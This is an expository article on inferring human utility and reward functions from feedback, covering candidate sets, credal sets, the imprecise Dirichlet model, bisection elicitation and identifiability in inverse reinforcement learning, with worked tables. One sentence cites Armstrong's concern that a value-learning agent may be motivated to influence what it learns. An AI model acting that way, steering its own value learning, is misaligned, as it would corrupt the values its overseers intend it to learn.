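# Learning human utility functions with sets of candidates and hierarchical priors

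## Utility functions, feedback and ways to represent not knowing

A utility function scores outcomes by how much a person values them. Economists use utility functions to describe consumers, and computer scientists use them to give machines a goal. An observer can't see a person's utility function directly and has to infer it from feedback, which can be choices, answers to comparison questions, or demonstrations of a task. For tasks with many steps, the utility function is usually written as a reward function, which gives a score for each state and action.

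Feedback rarely identifies a single utility function. A traveller who pays extra for a faster flight shows that she values her time, but many exchange rates between hours and dollars are consistent with her choice. The learner, human or machine, needs a way to represent which rates remain possible and how much weight to give each. The choice of representation matters because with some of them, no amount of further feedback changes anything.

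### What preferences fix and what they leave open

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Gambles can also be used to measure that function. Suppose a person likes coffee best, then tea, then water, and we assign coffee a utility of 1 and water a utility of 0. We offer her either tea for certain or a gamble that yields coffee with probability *p* and water otherwise, and vary *p* until she is indifferent. If that happens at *p* = 0.7, tea has a utility of 0.7.

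The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary. If we score water 10 and coffee 60 instead, the same indifference puts tea at 45. In general, if *u* describes a person's preferences, so does *v* = *a·u* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. The expected value of *v* is *a* times the expected value of *u*, plus *b*, so the ranking of gambles doesn't change. Preferences therefore fix a utility function only up to a positive rescaling and a shift. Ratios of differences are still meaningful because they are the same on every such scale. On both scales here, tea lies seven tenths of the way from water to coffee.

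Comparisons between certain outcomes constrain the utility function less than comparisons between gambles do. If a person says only that she prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, the utility of tea could be 0.01 or 0.99 on a scale where water is 0 and coffee is 1.

### How answers become evidence

To learn from an answer, the learner must assume something about how people produce answers. A feedback model supplies the assumption: for each utility function, it gives the probability of each answer or action. Statisticians call this the likelihood. Bayes' rule then combines it with a prior, the probabilities held before the feedback, to give a posterior, the probabilities held afterwards:

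posterior of *u* = (probability of the feedback under *u* × prior of *u*) ÷ (the same product summed over all candidates)

Suppose there are two candidates. Under *u*₁ the person picks coffee over tea with probability 0.9, and under *u*₂ with probability 0.3. Each time she picks coffee, the odds in favour of *u*₁ triple. From even odds, one coffee raises the probability of *u*₁ to 0.75 and a second raises it to 0.9. If she then picks tea, which has probability 0.1 under *u*₁ and 0.7 under *u*₂, the odds in favour of *u*₁ fall by a factor of seven and its probability drops to about 0.56.

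Bayes' rule cannot distinguish two utility functions that give every possible answer the same probability, because no answer changes the odds between them. The identified set contains the functions that would remain even with unlimited feedback, since they predict the same feedback as the true one. If the drinker above compares only sure things and makes no errors, this set contains every function that puts tea strictly between water and coffee. More comparisons of sure things would not shrink it, but questions about gambles shrink it to a single function, apart from scale and shift.

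### Dewey's value learners

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, applied this way of thinking to the design of very capable artificial agents. A reinforcement learning agent maximises its expected rewards, and Dewey argued that this goal does not match what people want. His alternative, the value learner, holds a pool of possible utility functions. LessWrong's *Value Learning* describes how the agent gives each function a probability based on its interactions so far, then maximises the expected value over the pool.

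A small invented case shows the effect. The agent can take one of three actions and has two utility functions in its pool:

| Action | Score under *u*₁ (probability 0.7) | Score under *u*₂ (probability 0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.70 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| Z | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

Y comes second under both functions but still has the highest sum, because it does fairly well under each. This result depends on how the functions are scaled. Multiplying every score under *u*₂ by twenty does not change the preferences that *u*₂ describes, but it puts Z ahead of Y by 6.00 to 5.89. Averaging over a pool therefore requires first putting its members on a common scale, for instance by giving the worst outcome 0 and the best 1 in each, and the person's choices do not determine which scale to use.

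Dewey's proposal requires someone to supply the agent with "an idea of what constitutes evidence about that utility function", meaning a feedback model. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) later examined another difficulty, that an agent learning its values while it acts may have a motive to influence what it learns. He gave an example of an agent without that motive.

### Four ways to record uncertainty about utilities

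Dewey's pool with probabilities is one of several ways to represent uncertainty about a utility function. In one version of the traveller example, the only unknown is how many dollars she would pay to save an hour.

A candidate set is the simplest way to represent uncertainty about a person's utility function. It contains the utility functions that the feedback and the assumptions have not ruled out, and it assigns them no probabilities. Suppose someone paid 40 dollars to save two hours, and on another day refused to pay 60 dollars to save one. If she never errs, she values her time at between 20 and 60 dollars an hour, and the candidate set contains the rates in that range.

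A single posterior adds that information. It might put most of its probability near 35 dollars and little near the ends. To compute the posterior, the learner needs a prior over the rates as well as a feedback model.

A set of priors, or credal set, contains several probability distributions. The learner updates each by Bayes' rule, which gives a set of posteriors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each have definite opinions but disagree with one another. The learner then reports a range for a quantity, from its lower expectation, which is the smallest expected value across the distributions in the set, to its upper expectation, which is the largest. These bounds are vacuous when they span the quantity's whole possible range.

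A hierarchical prior treats the parameters of the prior as unknown and learns them from many people or tasks. For example, travellers' rates might cluster around an unknown average. The learner places a distribution on that average, called a hyperprior, and after observing a hundred travellers it can make a decent guess about the next one before she has booked anything. For a single traveller, a hierarchical prior adds little, because averaging over the hyperprior gives one ordinary prior. A credal set keeps its priors separate instead of averaging them.

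### Why anyone would want more than one prior

A single prior has to assign probabilities even where there may be no grounds for them. Spreading the probability evenly isn't neutral, because the result depends on how one describes the unknown quantity. Suppose the learner knows only that the traveller's rate is between 1 and 100 dollars an hour. An even spread over dollars per hour puts half the probability below about 50 dollars an hour. An even spread over hours per dollar, which range from 0.01 to 1, puts half the probability below about 2 dollars an hour. In general, no single distribution can treat equal intervals alike for both a quantity and its reciprocal, but the set of all distributions can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this general argument to Jake Chandler.

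A second argument concerns how much evidence supports a probability. If about half of a coin's first hundred tosses were heads, one half is a well-supported estimate for the next toss. Symmetry also suggests one half for a coin that nobody has tossed. A single probability is the same for both coins, while a credal set can be {0.5} for the tested coin and the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the untested one. Defenders of single priors can reasonably reply that one more toss barely changes the first estimate but changes the second a lot, so the prior as a whole does reflect the difference in evidence. The argument from re-description seems harder to answer, and it matters most when feedback is scarce and the starting odds still determine which action looks best.

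Credal sets also have drawbacks. The priors in the set may recommend different actions, which calls for an extra decision rule. The range of probabilities can also widen as evidence comes in, an effect known as dilation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a coin puzzle by Roger White, and a similar case arises with feedback. Every prior in the set gives probability one half to the hypothesis that a guest liked the meal. In the guest's country a nod means either yes or no, and the priors in the set give "yes" every probability from 0 to 1. When the guest nods, the probability under each prior that she liked the meal becomes the probability that a nod means yes, so the range widens from exactly one half to everything between 0 and 1. A shake of the head would have had the same effect. Each individual update is correct. The range widens because the priors already differed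 on what a nod means, and after the nod they also differ on whether she liked the meal.

### Ten choices and a hundred choices

A set of priors can nonetheless support steady learning. A widely used example is the imprecise Dirichlet model, which Walley (1996) introduced in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*. Walley illustrates it with someone who draws coloured marbles from a bag of unknown contents and tries to predict the next colour. The model also applies to a person who repeatedly chooses between A and B, if each choice is independent and the chance of choosing A is fixed but unknown.

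Dirichlet distributions are a family of priors over such unknown chances. Each acts like a stock of imaginary earlier observations. Its total weight *s* gives the size of the stock, and a share *t* says what fraction of it favoured A. If the person then picks A in *a* of *n* real choices, the expected chance of A is

(*a* + *s·t*) / (*n* + *s*)

which is a weighted average of the prior guess *t* and the observed frequency. An ordinary Bayesian picks one value of *t*. Walley's model fixes *s* and keeps every *t* between 0 and 1. Letting *t* approach its two extremes gives the lower and upper expectations, *a*/(*n* + *s*) and (*a* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*), and their distance apart is *s*/(*n* + *s*).

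If *s* = 2 and a person picks A in 8 of 10 choices, the expected chance of A lies between 8/12 and 10/12. These bounds can be understood by imagining two more choices that went unseen. The lower bound counts both as B, and the upper bound counts both as A. If the person picks A in 80 of 100 choices, the range narrows to between 80/102 and 82/102. The last column of the table gives the largest standard deviation, a measure of spread, of any single distribution in the set.

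| Picks of A | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Width | Largest standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none observed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.13 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.784 | 0.804 | 0.020 | 0.04 |
| 800 of 1,000 | 0.798 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.013 |

As the number of choices *n* grows, the differences between the posteriors shrink at a rate of roughly 1/*n*, while each posterior narrows more slowly, at a rate of 1/√*n*. After ten choices, the starting prior matters about as much as the uncertainty within any one posterior. After a thousand, the starting prior hardly matters, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty is ordinary statistical uncertainty.

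The answer depends on *s*, which someone has to choose. In *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, Bernard (2006) explains *s* as the number of observations needed to halve the imprecision. With *s* = 2, the width of the range falls from 1 to one half after two choices. As *s* approaches zero, a single pick of A yields near-certainty that the person always picks A, while in the limit of infinite *s* the range never narrows. Walley suggested a value between 1 and 2, according to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009).

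The choice of *s* can matter even within that interval. Bernard calculates the probability that the true chance of success is one half or less after 8 successes in 10 trials. With *s* = 1, the probability is between 11/1024 and 56/1024, or about 1 to 5.5 per cent. The same calculation with *s* = 2 gives about 0.6 to 11 per cent. Someone who wanted to be 90 per cent sure that the person leans towards A would therefore be satisfied with *s* = 1 but not with *s* = 2.

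Even with larger values of *s*, the model can learn too fast. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which deals with failures that affect several components at once, concluded that this happens with *s* = 2 when some event has never occurred. In preference learning, the equivalent is an option that a person has never picked. After a hundred choices of A and none of B, the upper expectation for B has already fallen to 2/102, or about 2 per cent.

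The imprecise Dirichlet model requires the observer to choose *s*, but its range does not depend on how the observer sorts the options. If the person picks A 8 times in 10, a uniform prior over the chances of A and B gives A an expected chance of 9/12. If the observer adds a third category, "neither", which the person never used, the uniform prior gives 9/13. The imprecise Dirichlet model with *s* = 2 gives 8/12 to 10/12 in both cases. Walley considered this invariance a main reason to use the model, since an observer who starts out ignorant may not know what the options are.

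All these figures concern the chance that the person will pick A, not utilities. An 80 per cent rate of choosing A fits a strong preference with careless choices just as well as a slight preference with careful ones. Inferring a difference in utility from the rate requires a feedback model, and the narrow ranges in the table are not evidence that the model is right.

### Why complete ignorance teaches nothing

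The imprecise Dirichlet model assumes slightly more than complete ignorance, even though it starts with a range from 0 to 1 for the chance of A. It has to, because fully vacuous priors lead to vacuous posteriors whatever the type and amount of data. Walley showed this in a 1991 book, and *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) starts from his result.

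Suppose there are two candidate utility functions, *u*₁ and *u*₂, and the set of priors includes every probability for *u*₁ between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the feedback favours *u*₁ over *u*₂ by a million to one. A prior that began at even odds now makes *u*₁ nearly certain, but one that began at a million to one against *u*₁ has only reached even odds, and one that began at a trillion to one against is still at a million to one against. However strong the evidence, some prior in the set began with odds low enough to cancel it, so the posterior probabilities of *u*₁ still fill the whole range. This holds only if both candidates give the feedback some chance of occurring. If *u*₂ makes an answer impossible, and the learner discards any prior that gave the answer no chance, a single such answer raises the probability of *u*₁ to 1 under every remaining prior.

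Walley accepted the result as a natural consequence of a trivial state of belief, and recommended nearly vacuous priors instead. A near-ignorant set of priors is vacuous about the quantities of interest but not about everything. The imprecise Dirichlet model is an example. Before any data, it places no constraint on the chance of A, but it does constrain the product of the chances of A and B. That product could be as high as 1/4, but with *s* = 2 its expected value is at most 1/6 under every prior in the set.

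This small commitment is enough because the choices are observed directly. One pick of A rules out that the chance of A is zero, and one pick of B rules out that it is one. Piatti and colleagues attribute the model's success to ruling out these extremes, and they prove that the model can fail when the choices are observed with noise.

### Four questions for any method

Writers on this subject often say that a set "contracts" as feedback accumulates. The word can refer to a single posterior, to the distance between several posteriors, or to a candidate set, and one of these can shrink while another stays as it was. Four separate questions keep them apart:

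1. Does each posterior narrow as feedback accumulates?
2. Do posteriors that began from different priors come to agree?
3. How large is the set of utility functions on which they settle?
4. Does that set contain the person's true utilities?

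## Error-free comparisons and demonstrations

The simplest feedback model assumes that people never make mistakes. Someone who compares two options always picks the one with the higher utility, so each answer rules out every utility function that ranks the pair the other way. The learner therefore needs only a set of candidate utility functions, without probabilities, and well-chosen comparisons shrink that set very quickly. Demonstrations of a task are less informative, because even unlimited error-free demonstrations leave infinitely many reward functions in the set.

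### Halving the range of one weight

Suppose someone is choosing a flat and cares about two attributes, size and closeness to work, each scored from 0 to 1. Assume that her utility is a weighted sum,

*u* = *w* × size + (1 − *w*) × closeness

where the weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and is the only unknown. The learner shows her two flats. The first is larger by *d*, and the second is closer to work by *e*. She prefers the first when *w·d* is greater than (1 − *w*)*·e*, which rearranges to

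*w* > *e* / (*d* + *e*)

Each comparison therefore tests whether *w* exceeds a threshold, which the learner sets by choosing the flats. If the first flat's advantage in size equals the second's advantage in closeness, the threshold is 0.5. If the second's advantage is three times as large, the threshold is 0.75.

In bisection, the learner always tests the midpoint of the remaining range. Each answer halves the range, so its width after *k* answers is 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. Ten answers bring the width below 0.001, and twenty bring it below a millionth.

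The candidate set shrinks this quickly only if the questions can be chosen freely. Suppose the flats on the market allow only three thresholds, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and the true weight is 0.6. The candidate set then shrinks to the range from 0.5 to 0.8 and stays there, because every weight in that range predicts the same answers. That range is the identified set for those questions.

A Bayesian learner ends up with the same range. An error-free feedback model gives every answer a probability of 1 or 0, so Bayes' rule removes the part of the prior outside the range and rescales the rest. Any two priors that put some probability on every part of the original range will nearly agree about *w* once the range is narrow. Even a learner with a vacuous set of priors learns from such answers, and its lower and upper expectations for *w* are the two ends of the remaining range.

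### More than two attributes

With three attributes, there are three weights that sum to 1, and the possible combinations fill a triangle. A comparison corresponds to a straight line across the triangle, and the answer removes everything on one side of it. The same geometry holds for any number of attributes. If the person prefers option A to option B, her weights must satisfy

*w* · (A − B) > 0

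where A and B are lists of attribute scores and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. This condition cuts the space of weights along a flat boundary and removes one half-space.

In several dimensions a candidate set has no midpoint to test, but its centroid, or centre of mass, works nearly as well. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex body leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37 per cent, on each side. Candidate sets built from half-spaces are convex, so a question that cuts the set through its centroid eliminates at least that share of the volume, whichever way the person answers. After ten such questions, at most about 1 per cent remains.

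A small volume can still leave a lot unknown. In nine dimensions, halving the set's width in every direction leaves 1/512 of its volume, which can take up to 14 answers under Grünbaum's bound. With one unknown weight, a single answer halves the width. The remaining set can also be long and thin. The answers might determine the ratio of two weights very precisely and reveal almost nothing about the third. The volume is then tiny, but the best choice of flat may still be unclear. Minimax-regret elicitation, covered in a later section, chooses questions by the losses that remain possible instead of by volume.

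### One wrong answer

These results depend heavily on the assumption that people never err. Suppose the true weight is 0.6. The table compares a run of bisection without errors to one in which the person answers only the first question wrong, perhaps because she misread the description of a flat.

| Question | No errors: threshold and answer | Remaining range | First answer wrong: threshold and answer | Remaining range |
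|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, above | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5, below (wrong) | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75, below | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25, above | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.625, below | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.375, above | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5625, above | 0.5625 to 0.625 | 0.4375, above | 0.4375 to 0.5 |

After the mistake, every threshold lies below 0.5, and so below the true weight. She truthfully answers "above" each time, which narrows the range toward 0.5 and makes the learner more certain of the wrong value. After ten answers, the range runs from 0.499 to 0.5. It is as narrow as it would be after ten correct answers, and none of her answers contradict each other, but it misses the true weight by 0.1.

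The range always converges on the threshold of the question she got wrong, so the final error is the distance from that threshold to the true weight. People probably make the most mistakes when two options are almost equally good, and those mistakes cause only small errors. But misreading the first question would produce an error of 0.45 for someone with a true weight of 0.95.

The learner could detect the problem by asking a question whose answer already seems to follow from earlier ones. If it tests a threshold of 0.55, she answers "above", and no weight fits both that answer and her first one. The candidate set is then empty, so an assumption has failed, but the learner can't tell from this which answer was wrong, or whether her utility is a weighted sum at all. A learner that follows strict bisection never asks such a question, because the answer would add no information if people didn't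 err.

### What an optimal demonstration leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour in a task with many steps. In each state *s*, the demonstrator takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), and moves to a new state *s′* with probabilities that the learner knows. Her policy π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that she takes action *a* in state *s*. She tries to maximise the sum of her rewards, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γ<sup>*t*</sup>. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and lower values give future rewards less weight.

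Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell found in 2000 that infinitely many reward functions explain an optimal policy, even if the learner knows the whole policy. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a simple example in which an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. The candidate set for demonstrations is the feasible reward set, which contains all the reward functions under which the observed policy is optimal.

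Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, write this set as an intersection of half-spaces. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of a state, for example whether a square in a grid is white or grey. For each state *s*, each optimal action *a* and each alternative *b*, the weights must satisfy

*w* · (Φ(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*, *b*)) ≥ 0

where Φ(*s*, *a*) lists the discounted total of each feature that the demonstrator can expect if she takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows her policy. This has the same form as the condition for comparing flats. Each state in a demonstration acts like a small batch of comparisons between courses of action.

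But the learner can't choose those comparisons, and a task with finitely many states and actions supplies only finitely many of them. Once the learner knows the policy, watching it again removes no more candidates from the set. The inequalities also allow ties, so the set always contains the reward function that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal.

Those ties matter for an agent that picks a reward function from the set and maximises it, because with the zero reward it could do anything. Brown and colleagues therefore define a stricter set, which contains only the reward functions whose optimal policies are all optimal for the person too. This set can exclude a reward function that explains everything the person does.

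### One free number per state

A demonstrator who always takes the best action shows which action is best, but not by how much. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) analyses a demonstrator whose behaviour carries more information. She maximises her discounted rewards plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly she spreads her choices, so she takes every action some of the time and better actions more often. The learner has to know that she plans in this way and what the bonus's coefficient is, which is 1 in what follows. A later section drops the assumption that the learner knows how she plans.

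Let *v*(*s*) be the value of being in state *s*, meaning the total that she can expect from there on, and let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the value of taking action *a* first. Three equations describe her behaviour:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[*v*(*s′*)]

*v*(*s*) = log Σ<sub>*a*</sub> exp *Q*(*s*, *a*)

π(*a*|*s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *v*(*s*))

Here E[*v*(*s′*)] is the expected value of the next state. Taking the logarithm of the third equation and substituting the first gives log π(*a*|*s*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ E[*v*(*s′*)] − *v*(*s*), so

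*r*(*s*, *a*) = log π(*a*|*s*) − γ E[*v*(*s′*)] + *v*(*s*)

With unlimited data, the learner knows π, γ and the chances of moving between states, but not *v*. Cao and colleagues prove that every choice of *v* gives a reward function that produces the observed policy. If we pick arbitrary numbers for *v* and compute *r* from the formula, then *Q*(*s*, *a*) equals log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*). Because the probabilities π(*a*|*s*) sum to 1 in each state, the second equation returns the *v* we picked, and the third returns the observed policy. When γ is below 1, the equations have only one solution for a given reward function, so a demonstrator with reward *r* would follow the observed policy.

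Counting gives the same result. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *n·k* unknown rewards. The policy supplies *k* − 1 independent numbers in each state, because its probabilities sum to 1. That leaves *n* numbers undetermined, one for each state.

### A traveller between the coast and the town

Suppose a traveller is always in one of two places, the coast or the town, and each day she either stays or moves to the other. Her discount factor is 0.5. At the coast, she stays 80 per cent of the time. In town, she leaves for the coast 80 per cent of the time. The formula allows explanations besides the obvious one, that she likes the coast. In the table, *v*(town) is 0 and *v*(coast) takes three values.

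| Reward for | *v*(coast) = 0 | *v*(coast) = 2.77 | *v*(coast) = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| staying at the coast | −0.22 | 1.16 | −1.22 |
| leaving the coast | −1.61 | 1.16 | −3.61 |
| staying in town | −1.61 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| leaving town for the coast | −0.22 | −1.61 | 0.78 |
| *Chance of staying at the coast if only today counts* | *80%* | *50%* | *92%* |

The reward functions in all three columns produce exactly the same behaviour at a discount factor of 0.5, so a learner cannot tell them apart however long it watches her. Her reward depends only on where she will be next in the first column, and only on where she is now in the second. In the third, a day at the coast gives her negative reward, but she enjoys the journey there and hates the journey back.

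Adding the same amount to both *v*(coast) and *v*(town) only adds a constant to every reward, which never affects her choices. Only the difference between the two values matters, and the data don't constrain it. A Bayesian learner's posterior narrows as the percentages become precisely known, but it narrows to a family of reward functions rather than a single one. Two learners who began with different views about whether she values places or journeys will never agree, and a set of priors that was vacuous on that point stays vacuous.

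### Other environments and other discount factors

The three columns predict different behaviour in the last row of the table, where the discount factor is 0 and only today's reward counts. Seeing her stay at the coast on 80 per cent of such days would support the first column and rule out the other two.

Cao and colleagues generalize this to two demonstrators who have the same reward function but different discount factors or different environments. The formula for *r* holds for both demonstrators with the same *r*, so the two right-hand sides must be equal. This gives *n·k* linear equations, one for each state and action, in which the unknowns are the 2*n* values of the two demonstrators. If enough of these equations are linearly independent, they determine the reward function up to an added constant.

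Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for "different enough" that a computer can carry out. Put the coefficients of the equations in a matrix. The data identify the reward function up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2*n* − 1, where the rank is the number of independent rows. If the demonstrators differ only in their discount factors, a simpler test works: subtract the transition probabilities of each other action from those of the first, stack the results, and check for rank *n* − 1. In the coast example, staying minus moving gives

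| From | Next day at the coast | Next day in town |
|---|---|---|
| coast | 1 | −1 |
| town | −1 | 1 |

The second row is the first multiplied by −1, so the rank is 1, which equals *n* − 1. Two discount factors are therefore enough.

Rolland and colleagues prove that if a task has an exogenous variable, one that evolves regardless of what anyone does, no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the reward function. For example, if the traveller gets an extra 5 units of reward on every sunny day, wherever she is and whatever she does, her choices stay the same in every environment because she can't affect the weather. Stock prices and customer demand can also be exogenous, so the result applies to many economic problems. The paper also gives conditions under which a reward function that fits the observed demonstrators produces an optimal policy in a new environment, even if the true reward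 function hasn't been identified.

Another problem is that the learner has to estimate policies and transition probabilities from finite data, and a tiny error in a matrix's entries can change its rank. Cao and colleagues note that the linear equations need to be well conditioned, so that small errors in the inputs don't become large errors in the solution. If two discount factors are 0.90 and 0.91, the test may pass in principle even though the estimates are useless.

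The assumption of a shared reward function seems the hardest to satisfy, because two people with different discount factors are likely to value different things too. Observing one person in two environments is more convincing, as long as her tastes don't change with her surroundings.

Assumptions about the reward function can replace the second demonstrator. If the learner assumes that rewards depend only on the current state and not on the action, only the column of the table with *v*(coast) = 2.77 fits. The data can refute this assumption but not confirm it. If the traveller had stayed in town half the time, no reward function of this kind would have fitted her behaviour. But if her true rewards were those in the first column, the learner would infer the wrong function, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake. Cao and colleagues also show that a known end date can be enough if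 the reward function stays the same over time, the final state has a known value and the actions have sufficiently varied effects. As the end approaches, the demonstrator has less future to consider, so her behaviour changes much as it would with a lower discount factor.

Cao and colleagues cite work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh on demonstrators who always take the best action. If the learner can choose the environments, it can identify a state-only reward up to scale and shift. In the coast example, the scale could also be identified because the demonstrator was entropy-regularised, so doubling every reward would change how often it took each action.

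### Rewards that change over time

If rewards can change from one step to the next, the ambiguity is much greater because there is a free number for each state at each step. Shehab and colleagues studied this case in a grid of 25 squares over 50 steps, which leaves 1,250 numbers undetermined. They narrowed the choice by assuming that the true rewards are simple in one of two senses.

One version assumes sparsity, meaning that rewards switch only occasionally, as when a thirsty animal stops exploring and heads for water. The algorithm works backwards from the final step. It uses bisection to find the longest final stretch that a single reward function can explain, then repeats the process on the remaining steps. This provably gives the fewest possible switches and runs in polynomial time.

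The other version assumes that the reward at every step is a mixture of a few underlying features, and that only the proportions change. A matrix whose columns are the rewards at each step therefore has low rank. Minimising the rank is too hard, so the method minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard approximation. The features do not have to be known in advance.

To test the first method, they generated ten random reward functions with five switches each and measured how well the recovered time intervals matched the true ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and random labelling would score 0 on average.

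| Demonstrations | Agreement with the true intervals | Switches found (true number: 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.97 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 1.00 | 5.0 |

The method needed eight million demonstrations to recover the switches in a world of 25 squares. With less data, the learner has to allow for larger errors in the estimated policy. More reward functions then fit, including simpler ones, so the algorithm finds too few switches.

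They tested how well the second method transfers by learning rewards in an open grid and using them in two other grids, one with barriers and one with "sticky" squares. They measured the average log-likelihood of behaviour that was optimal for the true rewards, where higher is better. In the grid with barriers, their learned reward scored −1.252, close to the −1.250 of the true reward, while two earlier methods scored −1.324 and −1.355. Reusing the old policy from the open grid scored −1.285, better than both earlier methods, which shows that using a poorly chosen reward function can be worse than using none.

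With a simplicity prior, unlike with a second environment, the extra reward functions still fit the data, and the learner discards them because they are complicated. The proof guarantees the fewest switches, but not the true rewards. Even if someone's tastes drift gradually, the algorithm will describe them as a series of sudden changes.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

So far the demonstrators have been optimal, apart from the entropy bonus. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) ask what a learner can infer when every demonstrator falls short of the best possible result. They assume that the learner knows an upper limit ε on each demonstrator's shortfall, but they don't model how each person makes mistakes. The feasible set contains the reward functions under which every demonstrator's shortfall is at most ε.

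Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and shrinks it exactly when some reward function in the set would give the new demonstrator a shortfall above her limit. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler condition that is sufficient but not necessary. If the earlier demonstrators visited *m* combinations of state and action, and the new one spends a fraction α of her discounted time on other combinations, the set shrinks when ε is below α/*m*. With 50 combinations already visited and 30 per cent of her time spent on others, the condition holds when ε is below 0.006. This threshold is less strict than it looks, because Kim and colleagues scale rewards to sum to 1 over all combinations, which makes each reward small.

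The target is the set of reward functions under which the truly optimal policy is optimal. The gap measures how far the feasible set is from this target. It is the largest shortfall of the truly optimal policy under any reward function in the feasible set. Two guarantees bound the gap. The first applies if a mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and the demonstrators' limits are small. The second requires only enough variety among the demonstrators, even if none of them is near-optimal.

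To illustrate the second guarantee, suppose the learner wants to exclude every bad reward function, meaning one that gives the truly optimal policy a shortfall above 0.1. One demonstrator has a limit of 0.30 and a shortfall of 0.25 under some reward function in the target set. If she trails the optimal policy by more than 0.25 under a bad reward function, her total shortfall there is above 0.35. This breaks her limit, so the bad function is excluded. The guarantee holds if some demonstrator excludes each bad reward function in this way. This condition is hard to check in practice because it depends on the optimal policy, which nobody has observed.

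Two experiments compared the method with a version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which fits one reward function to everybody's behaviour. Both used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. In one, the first demonstrator knew one shortcut, the second knew two, and so on up to one who knew all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single, different shortcut. The figures give the truly optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps, so lower is better.

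| Experiment | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One shortcut each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One shortcut each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second experiment is more impressive because no demonstrator came close to optimal. Maximum entropy barely improved with more data, since it gives higher rewards to whatever people do often, including their shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with a small language model and five simulated demonstrators, each able to use one of five arithmetic tools. On average, the model trained with the feasible-set method scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for maximum entropy and 50 per cent for a constant reward.

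Closing the gap does not identify the true reward function. A reward that is equal everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it satisfies every constraint and stays in the set however many demonstrators there are. One way to choose among the remaining reward functions is to pick the one that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy. Another is to use a reward centroid, a central point of the set, which is discussed in the later section on acting under several utility functions.

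The limits are the method's weak point. If they are too loose, they rule out few reward functions. If even one is too strict, it may remove the true reward function, just as one wrong answer did in bisection, and the remaining set can still look reasonable. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance, but this procedure is not guaranteed to keep the true reward function in the set.

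### What each kind of feedback can determine

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what can't be determined about a reward function even from unlimited feedback of various kinds. They describe each identified set by the changes to a reward function that don't affect the feedback. Their reward functions can also depend on the next state, so they write *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*).

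One such change, potential shaping, assigns any number Φ(*s*) to each state and adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward. Along any path, the additions cancel except at the ends, so they don't change which action is best. The ambiguity in the coast example is potential shaping with Φ equal to −*v*. Another change, redistribution, applies when an action leads to one of two states by chance. It raises the reward for one outcome and lowers it for the other, keeping the expected reward the same.

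| Unlimited feedback | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| A policy that takes all the optimal actions and no others | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| An entropy-regularised policy with a known coefficient | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Error-free comparisons of gambles over complete courses of events | Scale, and shaping with an equal Φ at all starting states |
| Error-free comparisons of partial courses of events | Always the scale, and in some tasks any change that keeps zero at zero and preserves the order of single-step rewards |
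| Noisy comparisons of complete courses of events, known noise | Shaping with an equal Φ at all starting states |
| Noisy comparisons of partial courses of events, known noise | Nothing |

None of these sources constrains the reward for events that can't happen, and comparisons of complete courses also don't constrain it in states that nobody can reach from the start.

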